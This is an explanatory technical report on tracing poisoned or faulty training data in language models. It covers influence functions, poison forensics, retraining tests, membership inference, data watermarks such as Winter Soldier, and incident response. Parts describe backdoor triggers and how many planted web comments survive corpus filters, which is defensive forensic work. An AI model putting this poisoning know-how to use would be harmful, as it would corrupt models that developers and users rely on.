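A document that matches the output did not necessarily cause it, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal. In one example, a model correctly says the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the same words appear in at least ten training documents. Deleting any one of them would probably have made no difference. The model might also have learned the fact from documents that worded it differently, which an exact search would not find.

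Across a whole corpus, textual resemblance is a poor guide to which documents caused a model's prediction. *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets of the pre-training data to measure how the choice of training text affects a model's predictions on 500 test examples. It then compared these effects with the scores that several methods gave the documents. The scores from TF-IDF, a word-matching formula similar to BM25, had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the measured effects at all four model sizes (1 would be perfect agreement).

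That result applies less to long or unusual passages. Most predictions depend a little on a vast number of documents, but a long passage from an obscure article must come from some copy of it. A match is very strong evidence of the source if the corpus contains only one copy. If there are 30, the match doesn't show which copies mattered, so the investigator has to report all of them.

### Influence functions

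Influence functions are an attempt to estimate cause directly. They approximate how much a model's loss on a particular output would change if its developer removed one document and trained the model again. For a document z and an output q, the score is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the training loss. For each of the model's weights, the gradient ∇L(z) gives the rate at which the loss on document z changes as that weight increases. ∇L(q) gives the same rates for q, the output under investigation. H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each number in the gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged over the training data. Multiplying a document's gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move if that document were removed from the training data. A positive score means that removing the document would make the output less likely, so the document supports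 it.

An invented model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the output has the gradient (1, 1), document A has (2, 0) and document B has (0, 2). If the investigator ignores the Hessian and takes the dot product of each document's gradient with the output's, both documents score 2. Now suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight, so that the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Including the Hessian lowers A's score to 0.5 and leaves B's at 2. Removing B would have a larger effect because the loss is flatter along the second weight, which lets that weight move further.

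For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Practical methods replace it with something simpler. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, use a common approximation built from the gradients alone:

H ≈ GᵀG + λI

Each row of G is the gradient of one training example, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that makes the result invertible. Another approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and represents its curvature with two much smaller matrices. The crudest option ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly.

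The gradients are also too big to keep for every document, so researchers compress them. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, multiplied each gradient by a random matrix, which reduced it to 65,536 numbers and roughly preserved the similarities between gradients. At two bytes per number, the 365 million passages in their corpus would need about 48 terabytes, and 5 billion documents would need about 655 terabytes. Li and colleagues compress the gradients further by storing each one as the product of two thin matrices, which cuts storage by up to 20 times.

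The studies that have applied influence methods to the largest models so far have covered little training data. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with 50 billion parameters in 2023, though Chang and colleagues point out that the team searched only a small part of the corpus. In *dattri-LLM* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran several such methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, but each run covered only 512 training sequences.

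| Work | Largest model | Training data scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 50 billion parameters | A small part of the pre-training corpus |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | A complete pre-training corpus of 160 billion tokens |
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 110 billion | 512 sequences |

Only Chang and colleagues scored a complete pre-training corpus, and it was about 3% of the size of the corpus that OLMoTrace searches. An investigator with a corpus of trillions of tokens would have to run a text search first, then use influence functions only on the candidate documents it found.

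### How well influence functions work

The documents that most influence a factual answer are often not the ones that state the fact. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than their own gradient method, TrackStar, at finding passages that stated a given fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model's answer. They measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and checking how much more probable the correct answer became. Many of the influential passages didn't state the fact. Some, for example, made a common name more familiar to the model or showed what kind of answer usually follows such a question. Influential passages were more likely to state the fact when models were larger and trained on more text.

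The same experiments show how much results can depend on the number of documents searched. Each method's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a method that always ranked a correct sentence first would score 1. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 when each question came with about 300 wrong candidates, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. An investigator should be wary of accuracy figures from a small pool of candidates.

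Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences relevant to a fact or a grammatical rule. If a model learned something only when those sentences were present, they checked whether influence functions could find them. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations they tried. For grammar, 30% to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences were relevant, depending on the rule. For facts, at most 35% were.

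Some of the apparent errors may have been real influences. For facts from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A model can learn something useful from a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. But an investigator who held the top ten responsible would mostly be blaming documents that don't contain the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to unwarranted blame.

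Poisoning is harder still, because poisoned documents work as a group. Suppose a backdoor needs 200 documents and the attacker planted 250. Removing any one would leave the backdoor intact, so even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing it would be close to zero. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of slightly reducing a document's weight, which may not be zero, but they can still miss effects that depend on many documents together. *GRASP* (2026) tries to solve this by scoring whole sets of documents. Its tests so far have mainly used a model with 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens.

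Poisoned examples can also look very similar to clean ones. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers added the trigger "TY" to 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and changed the sentiment of the responses. Gradient methods were consistently poor at finding the poisoned examples. A method that used the model's internal representations of the text reached nearly 100% precision, so almost everything it flagged was poisoned. But poisoned examples were far more common in this test, at one in 20, than in the corpus described at the start of this section, at one in 20 million.

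The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models for that long. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret the score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence. A high score is a good reason to examine a document, but it is not enough to hold the document's author responsible.

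### Tracing poison by clustering and unlearning

An older method avoids scoring single documents by clearing large groups of them at once. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, designed it for classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. The investigator starts with an input that the model got wrong because of an attack. A program calculates how each training example affects the weights in the model's last layer and uses this to divide the examples into two clusters. It then makes the model unlearn one cluster by fine-tuning it to give equal probability to every category on those examples, while keeping its performance on the rest. The cluster is innocent if

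ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the attack input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model, F⁻ is the model after unlearning, and ℓ is the loss. If unlearning the cluster doesn't increase the loss on the wrong answer, the attack still works at least as well as before, and the program discards the cluster. It then divides the remaining examples again and stops when it can't discard any more.

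On image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the program identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions did much worse. They scored below 69% on both measures for a small set of images and had not finished on a larger set after 15 days. The poisoned examples the program missed also contributed less to the attacks. In one attack, removing them lowered the success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

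These results don't carry over well to language models. In the standard backdoor tests, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, so the poison formed a large and distinct cluster. When Gao and colleagues tried the method on code models with only 20 poisoned files in most of the tests, it missed between 17% and 89% of them. In a pre-training corpus, 250 documents would be a tiny part of any cluster, and each round of unlearning would require further training on billions of others. An investigator could still test groups by what happens without them, using a few thousand candidates from a text search, perhaps grouped by website or author. Such a test is better evidence of cause than resemblance alone, but unlearning only approximates what the model would have been without the documents.

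### Retraining without the suspected documents

The most direct test is to train one model on the corpus with the suspected documents and another without them, and see whether only the first has the fault. Retraining a commercial model would be extremely expensive, so the investigator uses a smaller one. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers with H100 chips to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same data, so the investigator needs several pairs. Three pairs of this size would take about 54 hours.

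Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments gave a clear result for grammar and a more confusing one for facts. After they removed sentences with words such as "anymore" and "ever" in their proper grammatical setting, their largest model's accuracy on such words fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were much harder to remove. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model had learned about 660. The team removed the sentences they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned one. The retrained model lost only 261 of the facts and still got about 400 right. The filters may have missed some sentences, and the model could have worked out some answers from related text.

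Documents may still be responsible for a fault that persists after their removal, because other documents may be enough to cause it. For example, bad scans and translation errors are two possible sources of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". An investigator with the corpus could train four models: one with all the documents, one without the scans, one without the translations, and one without either. If only the last model failed to produce the phrase, each source was sufficient without the other.

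The test also needs a control, because removing any documents changes a model slightly. The simplest control is to remove the same number of random documents. Dai and colleagues made this comparison for grammatical rules and found that accuracy fell more when they removed the sentences that influence functions had ranked highest than when they removed random sentences. This result is some of the best evidence that influence functions can identify real causes.

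A small model may not develop the fault. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, for example, worked on most prompts in their largest model but on few in their smallest. If the small model trained with the suspected documents behaves normally, the comparison is inconclusive, and the investigator has to try a larger model. A smaller corpus should still contain all the suspected documents, because the effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

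If the fault appears only in the models trained with the suspected documents, across several pairs of small models, then the documents caused it in those models. This is the strongest evidence any of these methods can provide. It applies to the original model only as far as the small models resemble it, and it does not show who wrote the documents or why.

### HALFLIFE and the route through comment sections

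Once the investigator has found the responsible documents, the next question is how they got into the corpus. Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments comes from HALFLIFE, a method they published in July 2026, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first is the probability that an outsider can place text on a page, the second that the text remains after a program converts the page to plain text, and the third that the document passes the curator's filters.

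For public comment sections, these are the 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% given earlier, which multiply to about 0.13%. The first comes from a search for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot. For the other two, the team replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages and ran them through the tools used for the open corpus Dolma 3. General rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the documents. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, leaving 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the planted text did not make pages much more likely to be removed.

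The 0.13% figure applies to pages chosen at random, which is not how an attacker would choose them. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Trying only pages with comment sections would raise the success rate to about 4% (71.9% of 5.5%) and reduce the number of pages needed to about 6,300, assuming that every comment section accepts the post. In a larger sample, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that didn't require an account.

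An investigator can also use these numbers to estimate how many comments were planted from how many appear in the corpus. If 250 turn up, there were probably thousands more on the web, and some may still be online with usernames and dates. If the website's owner confirms that only a few dozen were ever posted there, the 250 probably reached the corpus by another route.

HALFLIFE can also rule out poisoning routes. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. When they opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements were in separate frames, and none of the text in the page itself came from advertisers. An attacker is therefore very unlikely to poison a corpus by buying ordinary automated advertising.

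Some curators have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test of such rewriting, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. A search of a rewritten corpus for the exact wording of a comment may therefore find nothing even though the claim is there. An investigator should search for the claim in other words or go back to the original pages.

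All these estimates come from one crawl and one set of filters, and the team did not post anything on real websites. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser, so an investigator with access to the developer's own tools should rerun the suspected pages through them and use the resulting rates. Even then, HALFLIFE gives only the probability that a document entered the corpus, and a search of the finished corpus is better evidence of whether it did.

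### Records that make tracing possible

Finding a poisoned document is of limited use if nobody knows where it came from. Shan and colleagues say that their method must be combined with records of the data's origin to identify a bad supplier or a breach in the collection process. Five records are particularly useful, including the content hash, a short code computed from a document's text that changes if anyone alters even one character.

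| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source address | Find the website and look for related pages or accounts |
| Crawl date | Establish when the text was online and look up other snapshots of the page |
| Content hash | Confirm that the stored document is the one used in training, and find identical copies |
| Filter decisions | See why the document was accepted and find similar ones that were rejected |
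| Order of training | Identify the last checkpoint before the model saw the document and the first one after |

Crawl dates are most useful when compared. Graf and colleagues suggest that curators compare snapshots of the same page and treat new user comments as a warning sign. An investigator can make the same comparison to work out when a comment appeared. If comments on hundreds of unrelated sites appeared between the same two snapshots, they are much more likely to be part of a campaign.

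Curators have little reason to keep a record of the documents they reject, but those documents may contain most of the evidence. The filters Graf and colleagues tested would reject about 17 planted comments for each one they let through. An investigator who found 20 in the corpus might find more than 300 in the rejected material, with the same wording and perhaps the same usernames.

The retraining test can take much less compute if the model first saw the suspected documents late in training. The developer can resume from the last checkpoint before that point, leave the documents out, and compare the result with the original model. This tests the full-sized model while repeating only the final part of its training. The developer needs to have kept the checkpoints and a record of the training order, and to preserve both once an incident begins.

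## Showing that data was used when the corpus is closed

An author who suspects that a model was trained on her novel can usually prompt the model but not search its training corpus, and the same is often true of a regulator or a business customer. Extracting a long passage from the model would show that the novel was in the training data, but models never reproduce most of their training documents word for word. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, relies on weaker traces.

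### Scoring one document

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on the documents a model is trained on, so the tester sets a threshold and treats any text with a lower loss as part of the training data. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so this test can wrongly flag a routine weather report and miss a strange poem that was in the training data. Some versions of the score try to correct for this using the text alone. One compares the loss with the compressed size of the text, and another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

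A reference model, meaning a similar model trained without the text, gives a better correction:

s(d) = L_ref(d) − L_target(d)

L is the average loss per token on document d. Suppose the weather report has a loss of 1.50 in both models. The poem has a loss of 4.00 in the reference model and 3.97 in the target model. The weather report then scores 0 and the poem scores 0.03, so the poem is more likely to have been in the training data, although its loss is much higher.

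The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. It compares how probable the target's loss would be in each case:

Λ(d) = p(loss | trained with d) / p(loss | trained without d)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the text was in the training data. Few outsiders could afford this test on a large model, because each reference model costs about as much to train as the target.

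### Why early successes were misleading

To measure how well an attack works, researchers need some texts that were in the training data and some that were not. When a model's corpus is secret, the easy choice is to use texts from before and after its data cut-off. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as the unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a simple word-counting program told the two groups apart without using the model. The program identified 94.7% of the older articles while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best attack on that benchmark. An attack that seems to detect training data may therefore only be detecting that a text is old.

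Wang and colleagues removed the difference in dates by using open models whose developers had shuffled the corpus before training. They took a checkpoint from partway through training and compared text already used in training with text not yet used. Shuffling makes the two groups alike, and word-based programs could no longer tell them apart. Six published attacks also failed on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with none reaching a ROC-AUC significantly above 0.5, the score for guessing.

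In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results from 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best attacks averaged 0.68, and curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved scores by as much as 0.42, most of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. An author who compares an old novel with new ones could therefore easily get a false positive.

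### The strongest attacks so far

Membership inference results could be weak because the attacks use too little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, the ROC-AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Ten passes through the data raised it to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

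Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not training data. Extracting any of the other 713 would have been impractical, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A text can therefore leave a statistical trace in a model that would almost never reproduce it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the tester an almost ideal reference model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, after replacing a small part of the data. They had paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The reference was the developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order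 apart from the replacements.

For documents inserted once, the ROC-AUC was 0.767. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no score detected more than 1.6%. At the 3.8% detection rate, 79% of flags would be correct if half of the suspected documents had been in the training data, but fewer than 1% would be correct if only 0.2% had been.

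More copies make a document much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for scientific papers, the test caught 6% of them after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. Short question-and-answer posts were also easier to detect, and with their own threshold the test caught 52% after one copy. After full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, but the test became worse at identifying single documents.

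### Pooling many documents

A newspaper or a publisher can ask an easier question, which is whether a model trained on its collection. This is called dataset inference. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training improved the model's predictions of an inserted document by 0.0221 per token more than its predictions of the unseen partner, measured in the same units as the loss. The difference varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the noise by √n, so the expected result in standard errors is

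z = √n · 0.0221 / 0.0309 ≈ 0.72 · √n

One pair gives a test statistic of 0.72, which often occurs by chance. Thirteen pairs give about 2.6, above the 1.6 or so needed for significance at the 5% level. The team calculated that a test with 13 pairs would detect training on the collection 80% of the time. The test would need 14 pairs if the reference model were retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 if it were the checkpoint from before the last stage of training, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model publishes no such checkpoint, so an outsider would probably need more.

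The number of pairs matters less than whether the two groups match. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the inserted text, and the model's predictions also improved for scientific papers it had never seen. This improvement (0.0421 per token) was larger than the effect of including a particular paper (0.0232). When the team compared 13 unseen papers with unseen question-and-answer posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would make this error more certain, because averaging doesn't remove a difference between the groups.

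Outsiders often struggle to find matching texts for comparison. One proposal is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the final version is usually more polished. The deeper problem they identify is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the text itself. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne".

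Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference can't provide convincing evidence against a commercial model, since outsiders can't establish its false positive rate. Their objection is strongest for a single work that other people have quoted and discussed, and weaker for hundreds of obscure documents with well-matched controls, though the developer could still dispute the match. Even with matched texts, the test can miss real use. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on a corpus that included several sets of test questions, each less than 0.001% of the total. An existing dataset inference method detected only two of the sets.

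Most of these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the probabilities from the continuations a model writes, and reports results as good as those of many attacks that can read them directly. However, those attacks may themselves perform poorly on properly matched texts. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model on part of the suspected dataset and tests it on the rest, which is possible only if the developer sells fine-tuning. Neither approach shows how a model that never saw the data would have behaved.

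### Marking data in advance

Owners who have not yet published a dataset can avoid the problem of finding matched texts by adding a data mark, which is material that lets them show later that the dataset was used in training. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, add a random string of characters to every document in a collection, perhaps hidden in the code of a web page.

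Suppose a blogger has a computer draw 1,000 random strings. She publishes one, also chosen at random, in all her posts and keeps the other 999 private. Later she measures a model's loss on every string and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the model never trained on the published string, that string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The p-value is calculated with the same formula as for control passages in an extraction test. If four private strings had losses at least as low as the published one's, p would be 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

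Unlike the earlier tests, this one needs no reference model and no assumptions about the corpus, because the blogger created the control group herself. But she needs to choose the string at random and make sure it means nothing to readers, so that publishing it doesn't influence what other people write. She should also leave a dated copy of all 1,000 strings with someone independent. Otherwise the developer could claim she tried many strings afterwards and reported the best. If she tests 100 models that never saw the string, there is a 10% chance that at least one will rank it first, so she should report every model she tested.

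A positive result shows that the string was in the training data, but the developer may have got it from another site that copied her posts.

Wei, Wang and Jia looked for evidence at a realistic scale in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens. Its corpus happened to contain hashes, random-looking codes that programmers had posted online. They could reliably detect training on hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. Some of the longest, at 128 characters, gave strong results after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak results because all the copies were in one document. An owner should therefore use a long string and spread it over many documents.

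Copyright traps are made-up passages that an author repeats many times within a work. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they survive the quality filters it considers and the usual removal of duplicate documents, but not the removal of repeated passages. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) avoids this by changing a few words in each copy. A fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters memorised the altered copies nearly as well as exact ones. A trap gives the same statistical guarantee as a random string only if the author draws it at random from a recorded set of alternatives.

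Detecting random strings and traps usually requires token probabilities, but Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, need only the text a model writes. They choose 250 pairs of ordinary words at random and edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They collect 20,000 outputs from the model and check whether the chosen pairs occur together unusually often compared with other pairs. The test succeeded in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level, but only on models fine-tuned on the marked data. A mark in a pre-training corpus would make up a much smaller share of the text and might be too weak to detect.

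### Winter Soldier

A developer can stop a model from repeating its training data, which would hide a mark that the tester can detect only if the model repeats it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a mark that avoids this problem because its expected response never appears in the training data. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens. She publishes neither, only texts written to teach the model to connect the two.

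To write these texts, she needs a model similar to the one she expects to test. She calculates the gradient that training on the secret would produce, then searches for a text whose own gradient points in nearly the same direction. The search maximises

cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(text))

which is 1 when the directions are identical. Training on the text then moves the weights roughly as training on the secret would. A sample text in the 2025 preprint of the paper does contain scattered words from the secret, such as "fulfil" and "Walter". It is the complete prompt and response that are absent from the corpus.

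To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely choices. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a randomly chosen token has a chance of ℓ/V of being there if the model never trained on the texts. If T of the n response tokens are there, the p-value is

p = Σₖ₌ₜⁿ C(n, k) · (ℓ/V)ᵏ · (1 − ℓ/V)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with the sum starting at t = T

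C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. In the experiments V was 49,136, so when ℓ was 20, one token had about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. If three of the five tokens in a response were in the top 20, p would be about 1 in 1.5 billion. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secrets of five tokens each, Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, which corresponds to roughly 17 of the 20 tokens being in the top 20.

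The special texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, that was at most 500,000 tokens. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 750 million tokens, far more than most owners could publish. An owner might need much less if the number of texts matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for a simple backdoor, but nobody has shown this for Winter Soldier. The preprint also doesn't test whether the secret survives post-training. The texts are mostly gibberish, so a standard quality filter rejected all of them.

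Winter Soldier is a form of poisoning, because the owner places material in training data to change what a model does. The secret prompt works as a trigger, and Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the technique to plant harmful behaviour. A random string changes the model less, but it also works only if the model learns something the developer didn't intend. An investigator who finds the same meaningless string on hundreds of pages should therefore consider whether an owner put it there as a mark. A dated record would help the owner prove this.

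### What each method proves and what defeats it

| Method | What a positive result shows | Access needed | Removing duplicates or filtering | Refusing to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one document | Usually neither use nor memorisation | Token probabilities, ideally with a close reference model | Fewer copies leave a weaker trace | No effect if probabilities remain available |
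| Pooled test on a collection | Use, if the comparison texts match | The same, plus matched unseen texts | Fewer copies leave a weaker trace | No effect if probabilities remain available |
| Random-string mark | Use, and some memorisation of the string | Token probabilities | Can remove the string | No effect if probabilities remain available |
| Word-pair mark | Use in fine-tuning, but not memorisation of a passage | Generated text | Light editing weakens it only modestly | Blocks it if the model won't write the requested text |
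| Winter Soldier | Use, but not memorisation of a passage | The most likely choices for each token | A quality filter can remove it | No effect if the likely choices remain available |
| Extraction | Use and memorisation | Generated text | Fewer copies make it less likely | Can block it while the text stays in the weights |

Here, "use" means training the model on the text or a copy of it. A negative result from any of these methods is only weak evidence that the developer did not use the data. For example, rewriting web pages before training would defeat most random-string marks. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed nearly all random characters.

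### Inspection and published summaries

The most direct way to show that data was used is to search the corpus. In a lawsuit, a court can order a developer to let the other side's experts do this, usually under strict confidentiality. The experts should ask for the final corpus as well as the raw crawl, since a document found only in the crawl may have been filtered out before training. They should also search for altered copies and confirm that the corpus was used to train the version of the model in dispute. A data mark makes the search easier because a random string won't appear in the corpus by coincidence. If the mark test is positive but the string is missing from the corpus, the developer may have handed over the wrong version or an incomplete one.

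The European Union also requires some disclosure without a lawsuit. Under Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. This duty began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what the summary must contain. Providers must identify themselves and the model, and describe the types of data and their overall size. For pages they collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, though small companies may list fewer.

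A large newspaper can learn from a summary like this that a developer collected text from its website, but not which articles the model trained on. A small blog may not appear in the summary at all. The provider also writes the summary itself. An owner who detects their mark in a model can compare that result with the summary and ask the provider which listed source the marked text came from.

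## The first days of an incident: evidence, containment and notice

A developer usually has to respond to a suspected training-data fault before anyone knows what caused it. Tracing the responsible documents can take weeks, but users may run into the fault every day, and some legal deadlines expire within 72 hours. The order of the first steps matters because the quickest ways to stop the harm can also destroy evidence. A sound order is to declare an incident, name the person in charge, copy the evidence, find which other models and products share the data, contain the fault, and notify the people who need to know. If there is immediate danger, for example if a model is running an attacker's commands on customers' machines, the developer should take the model offline before copying the files.

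### Declaring an incident and naming who decides

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to declare an incident when events meet predefined criteria, after considering known causes of false alarms. Much of the newer guidance on AI incidents builds on this document. Most organisations write their criteria with break-ins in mind, but an attacker can poison training data by posting comments on a few thousand public websites, without touching the developer's computers. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that many AI security incidents would not set off ordinary security alarms.

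A sudden change in behaviour is also a poor criterion, because a model poisoned in pre-training has the fault from its first day in use and there may be no change to notice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand, does suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance are more likely to come from changing inputs, and abrupt ones from an attack.

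The model's output is a good basis for declaring an incident. A developer could declare one when a harmful answer keeps recurring in new conversations with retrieval off, or when the model continues a private document word for word for 50 tokens. Neither result proves poisoning, so the developer should record the event as a suspected training-data fault until there is evidence of intent.

One person should then make the decisions. The table of roles in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes an incident commander accountable for declaring the incident and for taking a model offline, while AI engineers do the technical work. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, slides from Google's Trust & Safety group, calls this person the "single-threaded owner" and also gives them the job of keeping the shared record of the incident.

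The coalition's table needs two changes for a pre-training incident. It lists lawyers only as people to inform when someone declares an incident, but they should take part in that decision because legal deadlines may already be running. It also lacks a role for whoever manages the corpus, who may be the only person who knows where the rejected documents are and which other models trained on the same text.

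### Saving the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containing an incident. Many companies delete old logs and checkpoints on a schedule, so the first step is to suspend that schedule.

| Evidence | What to save | How a developer can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files in use, with the program that splits text into tokens | An update overwrites them |
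| Checkpoints | The saved weights, everything needed to resume training, and the order of the data | Routine deletion frees up storage |
| Corpus | The final text, the raw crawl, the rejected documents and all content hashes | Someone removes the suspected documents from the only copy |
| Logs | Prompts, standing instructions, retrieved pages, settings and model version | They expire |
| Raw outputs | The text before any filter, with token probabilities if possible | A new filter blocks or rewrites them |
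| Source pages | The live pages, with usernames and dates | The author or the website deletes them |

Copying a model takes little storage. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. A checkpoint from which the developer can resume training is larger, because it typically also stores two running averages for every weight. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, it takes up 840 gigabytes. The text of a 15-trillion-token corpus takes up roughly 60 terabytes, so the developer may prefer to lock the existing copy against changes rather than make another.

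Investigators should hash each file when they copy it, store the hashes where the response team can't edit them, and work only on copies. NIST counts the data collected in an incident as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution, and recommends keeping a protected record of every action taken. The saved logs and outputs may contain users' private messages or the home address that prompted the complaint, so only a few people should have access to them.

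Raw outputs are easy to overlook, but answers vary between runs, so an investigator may never reproduce the one a user complained about. A deployer that rents access to someone else's model can't copy the weights, so it should save each request and response with the model's version number and ask the developer in writing to keep that version.

Some published advice puts these steps in a risky order. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, wrote its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who may know little about generative AI. In the chapter on preparation, it tells teams to secure the training data after a poisoning attack. But the detailed checklist for preserving models, logs and datasets comes under post-incident activity, after instructions to shut down the serving infrastructure and remove the model's container (the software package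 it runs in). A team that followed the guide in order could delete logs stored in the container before reaching the instruction to save them.

Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### Finding what else shares the data

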